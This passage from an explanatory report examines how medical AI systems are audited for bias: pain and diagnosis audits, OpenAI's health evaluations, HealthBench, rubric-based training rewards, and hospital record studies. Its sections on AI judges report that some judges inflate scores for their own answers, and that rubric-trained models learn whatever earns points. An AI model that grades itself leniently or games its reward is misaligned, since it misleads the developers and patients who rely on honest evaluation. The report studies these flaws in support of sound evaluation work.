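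The first study's problem was that it had six cases, however many times the models answered them. The smallest difference that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.80 × s / √n,

where n is the number of cases and s is how much the difference between two identities varies from case to case. If s is 25 percentage points, six cases can detect a difference of 29 points and 50 cases a difference of 10. Detecting 3 points would take about 540 cases. Running each case more often averages out the model's randomness, but it cannot make six cases represent all the ways in which people are in pain.

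The audit also had trouble detecting bias when the models' answers barely varied. In a pilot, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of answers. A copied rating shows no bias, so Young and Matthews removed it and described the patient's behaviour instead. Even then, Llama 3.2 gave the same rating to every patient within each of the six cases. In the Q-Pain cases, 9 of 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer one more often to anyone else. The dataset's reference answer is to offer an opioid in all 50 cases, so the audit can't show whether a model would wrongly give opioids to one group more than another.

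Young and Matthews did not register their plans in advance, and they wrote down their two hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. They drafted the six cases with an AI model, and no clinician reviewed them. The proprietary models were small and inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Still, the pain ratings are good evidence that in this narrow task these models do not repeat the well-known human bias.

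The differences between models were much larger than those between patients. For a White man, the share of answers that recommended the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Two copies of Google's Gemma 3 differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the higher dose, depending on how and where they ran. A hospital that installs its own copy of a model therefore can't rely on an audit of another copy.

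### Names and explicit labels

Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race or sex. A model given the description "a 38-year-old Black woman" may therefore respond more carefully than usual, as the clinicians in the crisis-line experiment may have done. A less obvious cue, such as a name, could avoid triggering that caution.

Young and Matthews tested their cases with explicit race labels and with names. They expected the names to expose a bias that the labels had hidden, but found none. With labels, Black patients received slightly higher pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, typically by 0.03 points. With names, Black patients' ratings were higher in 12 of 17, and the typical difference was 0.02 points. This would fit a model that responds more cautiously to the word "Black", but the difference is clinically trivial and the study did not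 test that explanation.

Names also suggest age, class and region, which can distort these tests. Gemma 3 at first seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than a White man's. The six cases used two White male names, and almost the whole difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than he did, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, Young and Matthews might have reported a bias against White men. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, but using several names per group is an easy precaution.

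Their review of other research describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group, such as a name and an explicit label, led to different conclusions about bias, sometimes in opposite directions. Testing with a single cue can therefore make a model look fair or unfair by accident, which is another reason to vary the cue.

### Studies that did find differences

Other work found much larger effects. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 descriptions of patients and asked ten model configurations for the most likely psychiatric diagnosis. Half the descriptions were clear cases of anorexia, and the rest were deliberately ambiguous and could also suggest depression or another eating disorder. An opening passage gave the patient's race, gender, age, income, command of English and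 place of residence.

In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed depression in 25% of answers about White patients, 62% about Black patients and 71% about Latine patients. All ten configurations were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White ones. If those patients had anorexia, they could be treated for the wrong illness.

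Randomness can't explain gaps of this size. McCalla and colleagues reran 192 of the descriptions on eight of the configurations with a slightly different randomness setting, and 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same. Half of those descriptions were clear cases, but even if every change occurred in the ambiguous half, 95% of the ambiguous diagnoses would still have stayed the same.

In 720 answers about White female patients, the models never diagnosed depression, but they diagnosed it in about half of the answers about White male patients. Ten different models might all show such an absolute stereotype, but a fault in how the researchers assembled the descriptions could produce the same pattern, so the result needs checking. Outsiders can do this because the researchers have published the full set of descriptions.

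The models were also old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and Anthropic withdrew the two Claude versions before the team could include them in the randomness check. The instruction to give one diagnosis and nothing else may have exaggerated the differences, because a model that favoured depression only slightly could not indicate its uncertainty.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. They added a phrase stating the patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed their answer in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. But they report no noise floor. Another study that Young and Matthews review found floors between 2.5% and 23.7% across six models, so randomness alone might account for much of the 20.3%.

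The added phrase could also contradict the question. In one example, it introduced a 45-year-old White man, but the question described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. A model that changes its answer when given contradictory details is not necessarily biased. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed age could interfere with the case, and they describe the test as a stress test that does not isolate the effect of race or sex. Their rates for the individual models also average 36%, which does not match the overall figure.

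The pain audit and the eating-disorder study are harder to reconcile. Both stated race openly, so caution about explicit labels can't be the whole explanation. The models differed, and newer ones may be less biased. The tasks differed too. The clinical details largely determined the pain ratings, but the ambiguous eating-disorder cases left the diagnosis open, and a model may then rely on what it associates with the patient's race. The same models showed no bias in the clear anorexia cases, which fits this explanation.

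Other audits suggest that tests may need to vary more than race and sex. Young and Matthews describe a triage study that checked models' priorities against what later happened to patients. Mentions of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not. In their own earlier audit, changing only the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model. An evaluator who tests only race could miss the group that a system treats worst.

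Outsiders could find out whether the models or the cases explain the conflicting results by giving the same current models both the pain cases and the ambiguous eating-disorder cases. They would need to run each prompt several times and use several names for each group. Both sets of cases are public, and the fees would be small at the prices Young and Matthews paid.

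## What developers' own evaluations measure

Outsiders can usually test a health model only once it is on sale. Its developer can also test it for months beforehand, hire hundreds of physicians and study how people use it after launch. OpenAI is the best-documented case because it published several accounts of its health testing during 2026.

### How OpenAI tests its health answers

OpenAI's process starts with physicians' opinions of sample answers. By June 2026, more than 260 physicians across 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 answers, an average of about 2,700 each. They judge whether an answer is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful, and describe what a better one would contain. An AI judge can then use the resulting rubrics to grade far more answers than the physicians could read.

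A network this broad probably has fewer shared errors than a panel from one medical school. A physician in a rural clinic may notice that an answer assumes a scanner is nearby. But the number of physicians overstates the benefit, because raters with correlated errors are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. OpenAI could show where its physicians disagree by publishing their ratings by country or specialty, but its June announcement gives only overall results.

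The company also compares models with physicians, whom it asked to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 answers from people and models. The panel preferred the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, to those from the physicians and older models. It also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs or ignored the local healthcare system. Of the published results, the one on local healthcare systems comes closest to showing a difference between groups of patients.

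After release, automated monitors look for possible factual errors in health conversations, which total billions of messages a week. OpenAI reports that the share of answers with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, and the average could have fallen this much without any improvement for some groups. Suppose one group receives 5% of the answers and every group started with the same error rate. If the rate fell by 75% for everyone else and not at all for that group, the overall fall would be 71%. A factual check would also miss the bias in the emergency department, because the system could truthfully tell each woman that guidelines allowed a follow-up appointment.

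In July 2026 Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health products, told reporters that the company's latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). The figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluations. The outside test of ChatGPT Health was much less favourable, though it had only four emergency vignettes. Neither result shows whether the models recognise emergencies equally well in different groups.

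OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* introduced the company's first dedicated evaluations for users under 18, which test whether the models meet safety standards for teenagers. A model could meet those standards and still give a 15-year-old worse medical advice than it gives a 50-year-old.

### Whether the same ratings also train the model

OpenAI's June announcement presents the physicians' rubrics as a way to measure answers, but other OpenAI statements also connect the physicians with training. In January, OpenAI (2026) wrote that their feedback had "directly informed model training", and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described the physician-led approach as "built directly into the model". OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions "dedicated training" for health in one passage and physician-written rubrics for measuring progress in another.

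So the physicians have contributed to both, but these statements don't show that any single rating or rubric was used for both. OpenAI may well keep separate sets.

Like the random split of HealthBench, separate sets would guard against memorised answers but not against an error that the physicians share. To check for such an error, OpenAI could have health equity experts and physicians from outside the network rate a sample of the same answers, then publish the differences for each group of patients.

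### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a public benchmark for tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot, such as case advice, documentation and research. It has 525 conversations and 1,135 grading criteria. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* adds that physicians adjudicated the material in several stages, and that OpenAI selected examples for quality, representativeness and difficulty.

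The selection made the test hard. Physicians had deliberately tried to expose a model's weaknesses in about a third of the examples, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians answering questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7.

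These scores are shares of the available points, so the physicians did not get 56% of their answers wrong. Physicians often score poorly on checklists that other physicians wrote. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark from the technology company Alibaba, physicians answered 285 cases and other physicians graded the answers against 30 criteria per case. The answers met only 34% of the criteria. Some of the omissions may have been serious, but others were probably things a physician wouldn't need to tell a colleague.

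Neither the launch coverage nor OpenAI's later announcements give HealthBench Professional results by patient group. Zheng's team reports results by task, specialty, difficulty and whether the reader is a patient or a professional, but not by patient group, although its rubrics include fairness. OpenAI's dataset is public, so outsiders could sort the conversations by patient group themselves. But a group that appears in 5% of them would have about 26 conversations, and those would concern different illnesses from everyone else's. Rewriting each conversation for several patient identities would give a fairer comparison.

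Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI also had physicians test it in 6,924 conversations during their daily work, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. This is good evidence that gross errors are infrequent, but the emergency department's system might have passed the same test.

### What happens when a rubric includes equity

A benchmark can count an omission only if someone has written a criterion for it. Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) argue in *WHBench* that HealthBench lacks criteria for health equity. Their own test of 47 questions about women's health includes two such criteria, one for biased language and one for social circumstances that affect care, such as income and insurance.

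The evaluation covered 22 models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the model, 78% to 93% of answers met the language criterion, but only 0.7% to 19.1% met the criterion on social circumstances, the lowest pass rate of the 23 criteria. Google's earlier study of rater groups had also asked people about answers that overlook social circumstances, but its raters had to notice the omission themselves. With a written criterion, an AI judge checks every answer for it.

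The low pass rates may exaggerate the problem. Only four questions were designed to expose gaps in health equity, and one of the others asks for the diagnostic criteria for polycystic ovary syndrome, which a complete answer can give without mentioning insurance. The two AI judges also agreed poorly on equity after correction for chance (kappa = 0.15).

The criterion has little effect on a model's total score. Passing it adds 3 points and failing it subtracts 2, on a scale that runs from −58 to 92, so the difference is 5 points out of 150, or about 3.3% of the scale. A developer trying only to raise the total could gain more by improving on other criteria.

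### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics matter more when developers use them for training, because a model then learns to produce whatever earns points. *Health-SCORE*, from a team at Optum AI, describes in detail one way to do this. The team started with HealthBench criteria for tasks that involve health data, such as summarising laboratory results. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts revised the groups until 29 general criteria remained. One covers inventing facts that the record doesn't support.

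For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria. The model in training writes several answers, and an AI judge checks each one against those criteria. An answer gains 1 point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses 1 point for each undesirable one. Criteria it doesn't meet score 0. The reward is the total divided by the number of criteria. If there are four desirable criteria and one undesirable one, an answer that meets only three of the desirable criteria gets 3/5, or 0.6. If it also meets the undesirable one, it gets 0.4. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the average for that question.

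The team tested the model on conversations kept out of training and scored it with the original HealthBench rubrics, which physicians had written for individual conversations. Scoring it on those 29 criteria would have measured how well it had learned to increase its training reward. The team also used CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different questions and criteria, where models trained with Health-SCORE did better than models trained with the simpler rewards the team tried.

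This avoids the most obvious circularity. But the 29 criteria came from HealthBench, so the HealthBench results can't reveal an error that its physicians shared. CSEDB is a more independent check because different experts wrote it, though they could share some of the HealthBench physicians' medical habits.

Suppose emergency physicians write the criterion "recommends a same-day scan for typical chest pain", and by "typical" they mean the pattern they learned from male patients. A model can then send home women with other symptoms without losing points in training. Such an error would survive testing on new conversations, because the model would get full marks under the same criterion. The Optum team itself warns that its rubrics may pass on or amplify biases in the original benchmark, and recommends regular audits.

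### Faults in the criteria

Physicians can also write criteria that are medically sound but measure poorly. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (September 2026), Dixit and Hosseini looked for such faults in HealthBench Professional. An AI judge classed 65.4% of the criteria as rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 29.6% as bundles of several requirements. Under the majority verdict of five judges, the figures fell to 55.9% and 11.3%. These rates are rough because the judges often disagreed about which criteria were faulty and no physician checked their verdicts.

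The experiment on bundled criteria is stronger evidence. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points to an answer that includes any one of three pieces of advice. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into separate items, in this example worth 2 points each, and had the same AI judge regrade the same answers. In conversations with a criterion of this kind, scores fell by as much as 15.9 points on average. Splitting criteria that required all of several things raised scores, because answers could then earn partial credit. Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out, and the ranking of six models didn't change.

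A stable ranking is reassuring when choosing between models, but a bias audit compares how a model treats different patients. If a model gives a White patient pain relief, a follow-up date and a list of warning signs, and gives a Black patient only the follow-up date, a criterion met by any one of the three will score both answers the same. Dixit and Hosseini did not test for this. An evaluator could expose the difference by splitting the criterion, without collecting new answers.

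### AI judges that favour their own family

The AI judge is another possible source of error. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the original HealthBench. The model agreed well with physicians overall, but it could still have favoured OpenAI's models.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own and one another's HealthBench answers. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges from different model families, then subtracted the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than 4 points out of 100, and Google's smallest Gemma model inflated its own by almost 11. The Claude and Llama judges were no more likely to wrongly pass their own answers than those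 of unrelated models.

These figures were measured against the majority verdict of AI judges, which could also be wrong. However, Pombal and colleagues also found self-preference in programming tasks, where running the code shows whether an answer works. GPT-5 rarely misjudged these answers, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a faulty answer if it had written the answer itself. In a separate test, using a committee of judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

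Self-preference distorts comparisons between companies' models more than comparisons between patient groups. If a model grading its own answers adds 4 points for both men and women, the gap between the two groups stays the same. The gap would change if the model were more lenient on criteria that matter more for one group. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referral than for those about accuracy, so a company should be wary of letting its own model grade whether its answers refer women with chest pain to urgent care.

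WHBench has a related weakness. Its main judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two Claude models ranked first and second. A second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the models in a similar order overall, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the whole result.

### A benchmark led from outside the companies

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) offers a comparison with the developers' tests. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard lead the project, and its funders include US public agencies and a private foundation. No AI company ran it, though some of its authors have consulted for Google or Meta.

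The 100 core cases come from real questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. For each case, the team listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 (severely harmful to recommend) to 9 (severely harmful to omit). In all, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings. An AI judge checks which of these actions a model recommends.

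The 20 main language models and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions matter for bias because they are easy to overlook when the rest of the answer is sound, as with a missing referral. In the same project, 101 physicians wrote plans for some of these cases. Those with access to AI did better than those without, but they often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested.

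On 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings fell within a three-point range. This agreement is useful for scoring, but it can't rule out a shared error, and most of the specialists worked in academic medical centres. Even a small shared error can affect the scoring in an important way, for example if the specialists slightly misrate a same-day heart scan that merits a 9 given the patient's true need.

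| Rating that all three physicians give the scan | How the benchmark classes its omission | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Severe harm | 24 |
| 8 | Moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Mild harm | 1 |
| 6 | No harm | None as an omission |

If the physicians rate the scan at 9 for men and 8 for women with the same need, missing it in a woman counts a third as much as missing it in a man. One dissenting physician couldn't correct this, because an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. The rule sensibly keeps one alarmist rater from inflating the harm rate, but it also discards a warning when only one rater sees the problem.

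The list of actions has a similar limit. Eight AI models proposed the actions, and physicians then merged and reviewed them. If none of the models proposed an action that one group of patients needs, it could be missing from the list, and the benchmark would not penalise a model for omitting it.

Evaluators with different funding can therefore make the same errors. Wu and colleagues' independence does have other benefits. Companies can't tune their models to the 70% of cases that remain private, and the team publishes results for all the companies' models side by side. Its AI judge ran on Google's models, so the team checked for favouritism by repeating the grading with a Claude model. OpenAI's models ranked highest both times.

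The team also found some evidence that differences in models' errors are useful in themselves. When one AI model reviewed another's advice, the final answer scored 2.6 points higher on average than when a model reviewed its own. The gain depended on a strong model doing the final review.

With a modest change, NOHARM could test directly for bias. For each case, specialists approved ten changes to the details that should not affect the right advice, and every model did worse on the altered versions. The published results compare AI systems, but the same method would work with changes to race, sex or insurance in cases where these should make no difference.

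### What internal teams can do

A developer's own staff can do several things that outside benchmarks can't replace, including finding faults before they reach patients. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Health to a small group in January 2026, and physicians tested it extensively before the company opened it to US users in July. An internal team can also rerun a test on each new version, whereas the model may have changed by the time outsiders publish.

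Internal teams also know how people use the product. OpenAI found that people with access to its separate health section had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. It redesigned the product so that people could use their connected health information in any conversation. An outsider who tested only the health section would have missed most of those users' health conversations.

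Developers have enough data to make internal checks for bias very precise, at least potentially. Suppose monitors flag 1% of health answers and a developer can identify 10 million answers for one group. It could then detect a difference of about a hundredth of a percentage point between that group and everyone else. Few outside studies could match that precision. But the developer would have to know which group each patient belongs to, and people often ask on behalf of a child or parent. It would also need a better measure of bias than factual errors.

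Developers seldom know what happens to patients after their models are used. Wu and colleagues note that privacy rules and governance limit AI companies' access to clinical data, and they call for companies and universities to build benchmarks together. OpenAI's product for hospitals leaves patient data under the hospital's control, so the hospital is better placed to study how the model's advice relates to patient outcomes. An internal team at the developer could supply the logs and the exact model version for that study.

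The greatest advantage of an internal team is that its employer can change the training, add a safeguard or delay a release, while an outside researcher can only publish and hope that the company acts. But the employer also decides which tests to run and which results to release, and a team that finds a gap between patient groups may have to argue for delaying its colleagues' launch. Outsiders see only what OpenAI publishes, so they can't tell whether its team has looked for such gaps and found none, found some and fixed them, or never looked.

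Outside critics have questioned whether OpenAI's own testing is enough. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* quotes one warning that 260 clinicians and 600,000 reviewed answers, the total in January, "may not be nearly sufficient" to catch the range of possible errors. In July a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. He and the nonprofit helping to represent him want the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe, Fierce Healthcare reports. Alexander responded that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions, and pointed to the company's physician-led testing.

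## Studies of patient records after deployment

If a hospital can link an AI system's output for each patient to the patient's later outcome, it can count the patients the system missed in each group, as in the emergency department example, without asking a panel to judge every answer.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, concerns a risk model much simpler than today's language models. It examined commercial software that picks patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing attention and primary care appointments for people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically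 put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's primary care doctor to consider enrolment.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's costs, diagnoses and laboratory results in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. These measurements strengthen the finding, because a count of diagnoses includes only illnesses that doctors have found. If doctors had overlooked more illness in Black patients, the true gap in illness would be larger than the gap in diagnoses.

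The researchers estimated how many people the algorithm passed over by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the next two candidates were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The top 3% contained about 3,000 yearly scores, so this would mean roughly 1,400 places for Black patients instead of 530. A real algorithm would probably achieve less, because the simulation used illnesses that nobody could have known about when the algorithm calculated the scores. The researchers also assumed that the patients with the most illnesses had the strongest claim to a place.

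### Why a check against cost would have passed

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need. The algorithm would have passed the obvious test for bias, which is to compare predicted costs with actual costs in each group. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues write that by this measure "one could call the algorithm unbiased".

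Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this cost gap, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Testing the algorithm against cost could not reveal this error, because it was also trained on cost. An auditor would have to test it against a measure of illness that does not share the error.

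The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one. Although the society was not the developer, it too measured accuracy by cost, so its comparison could not have revealed the bias.

Obermeyer's team then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

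| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these targets, and the three models did not differ greatly in how well they identified costly or ill patients. But the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The 26.7% figure is also a better guide to what a retrained algorithm could achieve than the simulated 46.5%.

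The hospital's doctors corrected very little of the bias. They could see information from the patient's record and decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random and 26.9% if the programme had chosen those predicted to have the most illnesses. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors' judgment can't fully explain the result, but it is consistent with the experiments in which clinicians accepted much of a system's biased advice.

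### How the developer responded

The researchers had no contact with the company until they had finished the analysis. They took no money from the company and signed no confidentiality agreement. When they presented their results, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new training target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

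The company therefore already had enough data to find the bias, and far more than the outsiders had. It had apparently never compared its scores with how ill patients of each race were.

The published study did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but hospitals were using the prediction to decide who needed care. The company added that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care.

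New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the regulators called the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not".

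The effect on patients is less clear. The researchers described an unpaid collaboration with the company and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. The 84% reduction came from a test on the company's data, so it doesn't show that any hospital received a corrected product. To find out what changed for patients, someone would have to repeat the original measurement at a hospital after the update. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to the magazine.

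### Which records the audit needed

The study also shows how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on the available data. An auditor with only the scores would have seen that Black patients ranked slightly higher on average, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, and might have decided that the algorithm favoured them. An auditor who also had the costs would have found no bias. The bias appeared only when the researchers added diagnoses and laboratory results.

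The researchers also needed to know what the algorithm predicted. Without that, they could have found the gap but not explained it or proposed a better target. They did not need a copy of the algorithm, which supports the earlier suggestion that outside evaluators should ask for patient records before they ask for a model's internals.

Privacy rules limit who can check these studies. Obermeyer's team could not publish the patient records, so it released its code and a synthetic dataset. Other researchers can use these to check the calculations, but they need a hospital's cooperation to test whether another algorithm has the same fault.

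### What an audit takes inside a hospital

Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, recorded how much work an audit took at Stanford's hospital and clinics. They tested two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Staff use such estimates to decide which patients to talk to about the care they would want near the end of life. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, made one model, and Stanford built the other.

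To avoid waiting a year or more to see who died, the auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. An answer of "no" counted as high risk. The audit therefore compared the models with clinicians' opinions rather than with actual deaths. In earlier research, the share of dying patients that clinicians identified with this question ranged from 12% to 93%.

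In primary care, Epic's model flagged 37% of the patients clinicians considered high-risk, compared with 27% in oncology and 20% in general hospital medicine. Stanford's model, which the team tested only on hospital patients, flagged 89% in oncology and 69% in general hospital medicine. When either model flagged a patient, clinicians agreed at least 76% of the time.

The comparison probably overstates the performance of Stanford's model. Clinicians could not see Epic's predictions, but they could already see Stanford's in the hospital's record system. One of the two oncologists who supplied the answers occasionally consulted Stanford's predictions for patients with rarer cancers, so the outcome data partly reflected those predictions.

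The auditors found no differences by sex, but in oncology Epic's model flagged only 2 of 22 high-risk Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was listed as "Other", and none of the 13 men among them. These numbers are too small to establish a bias. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 22 is about 1% to 29%, which just includes the model's overall rate of 27%, and the auditors had compared many groups. They also say they can't tell whether the model underestimated these patients' risk or the clinicians overestimated it. Checking later which patients had died could help answer that.

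The sample was small partly because the team had planned it to judge whether each model's overall predictions were too high or too low. It calculated that this would take 19 patients for oncology. Comparing groups takes far more patients, as the earlier calculations showed.

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours in each of the three settings, or about three weeks of one person's work. Processing and analysing the data took 48 of those hours, and the clinicians spent about nine answering questions. Lu and colleagues estimate that they could repeat the audit in 75 hours now that they have the code and presentations. A large hospital could probably spare the time, though a small one may have nobody who can do the analysis.

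The work still took 8 to 10 months, because the team had to recruit clinicians, wait for replies and obtain data from several departments. An employee with special access had to extract Epic's predictions. The team lost many cases when it matched clinicians' answers to predictions and patient details. In the two hospital settings, about a quarter of the answers had no usable match for Epic's model, and almost half had none for Stanford's. If those losses were more common in one group, they could create or hide a difference between groups.

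Recorded race was also a difficulty, because an earlier check at one of Stanford's clinics had found that it often did not match how patients described themselves. The team later surveyed ten clinicians and programme leaders who would help decide whether to use the models. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to regular audits, and five named lack of access to data. All ten said that results by patient group would affect their decision.

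### What a review of imaging studies adds

Combining studies from many hospitals could in principle overcome small sample sizes. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, tried this for US medical imaging. They selected 27 studies from 680 records and concluded that several had found lower accuracy or more missed disease in minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients.

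The review is weak evidence for how common or large such differences are. It gives no pooled estimate, because the studies used different methods and often omitted detailed results by race. Judging by the review's summaries, only about six of the 27 studies compared an AI model's performance between racial or ethnic groups. Others measured how long children waited in emergency departments, who received a prostate scan, or whether patients returned for follow-up. These inequalities in care don't show that an AI system reads one group's scans less accurately.

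The review also breaks its own selection rules. Ojukwu and colleagues say they excluded narrative reviews, studies of children only and AI that does not use images, but their list contains all three. One of the studies they cite for lower accuracy in minority patients tested breast ultrasound software, and its title begins "Validating racial and ethnic non-bias". Ojukwu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence extends beyond the FDA-cleared imaging tools they meant to study.

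The review includes some directly relevant work, such as a study of chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in underserved patients. It also includes two surveys of FDA-cleared devices, which found that many manufacturers had not adequately reported the race or other characteristics of the patients in their tests. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether anyone has tested a product on patients like its own.

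### Developers' figures and outsiders' figures

Researchers have checked developers' claims most thoroughly for the prediction tools built into Epic's record system, which had 41.3% of the US market for hospital inpatient records in 2025. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 independent studies of these tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares the review's pooled results with Epic's own, using the AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

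| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Independent studies, pooled | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The widest gaps between company and independent results are for missed appointments, end-of-life care and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic reported only a range, not a single figure, for its first sepsis model. But for deterioration, independent testers got almost exactly the same result as the company, so independent testing does not always produce a worse score.

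The difference for readmission is small. Epic's confidence interval and the one from Patel and colleagues are printed as 0.73 to 0.74 and 0.68 to 0.73. They meet at 0.73, although Patel and colleagues write that they do not overlap.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the company's claim.

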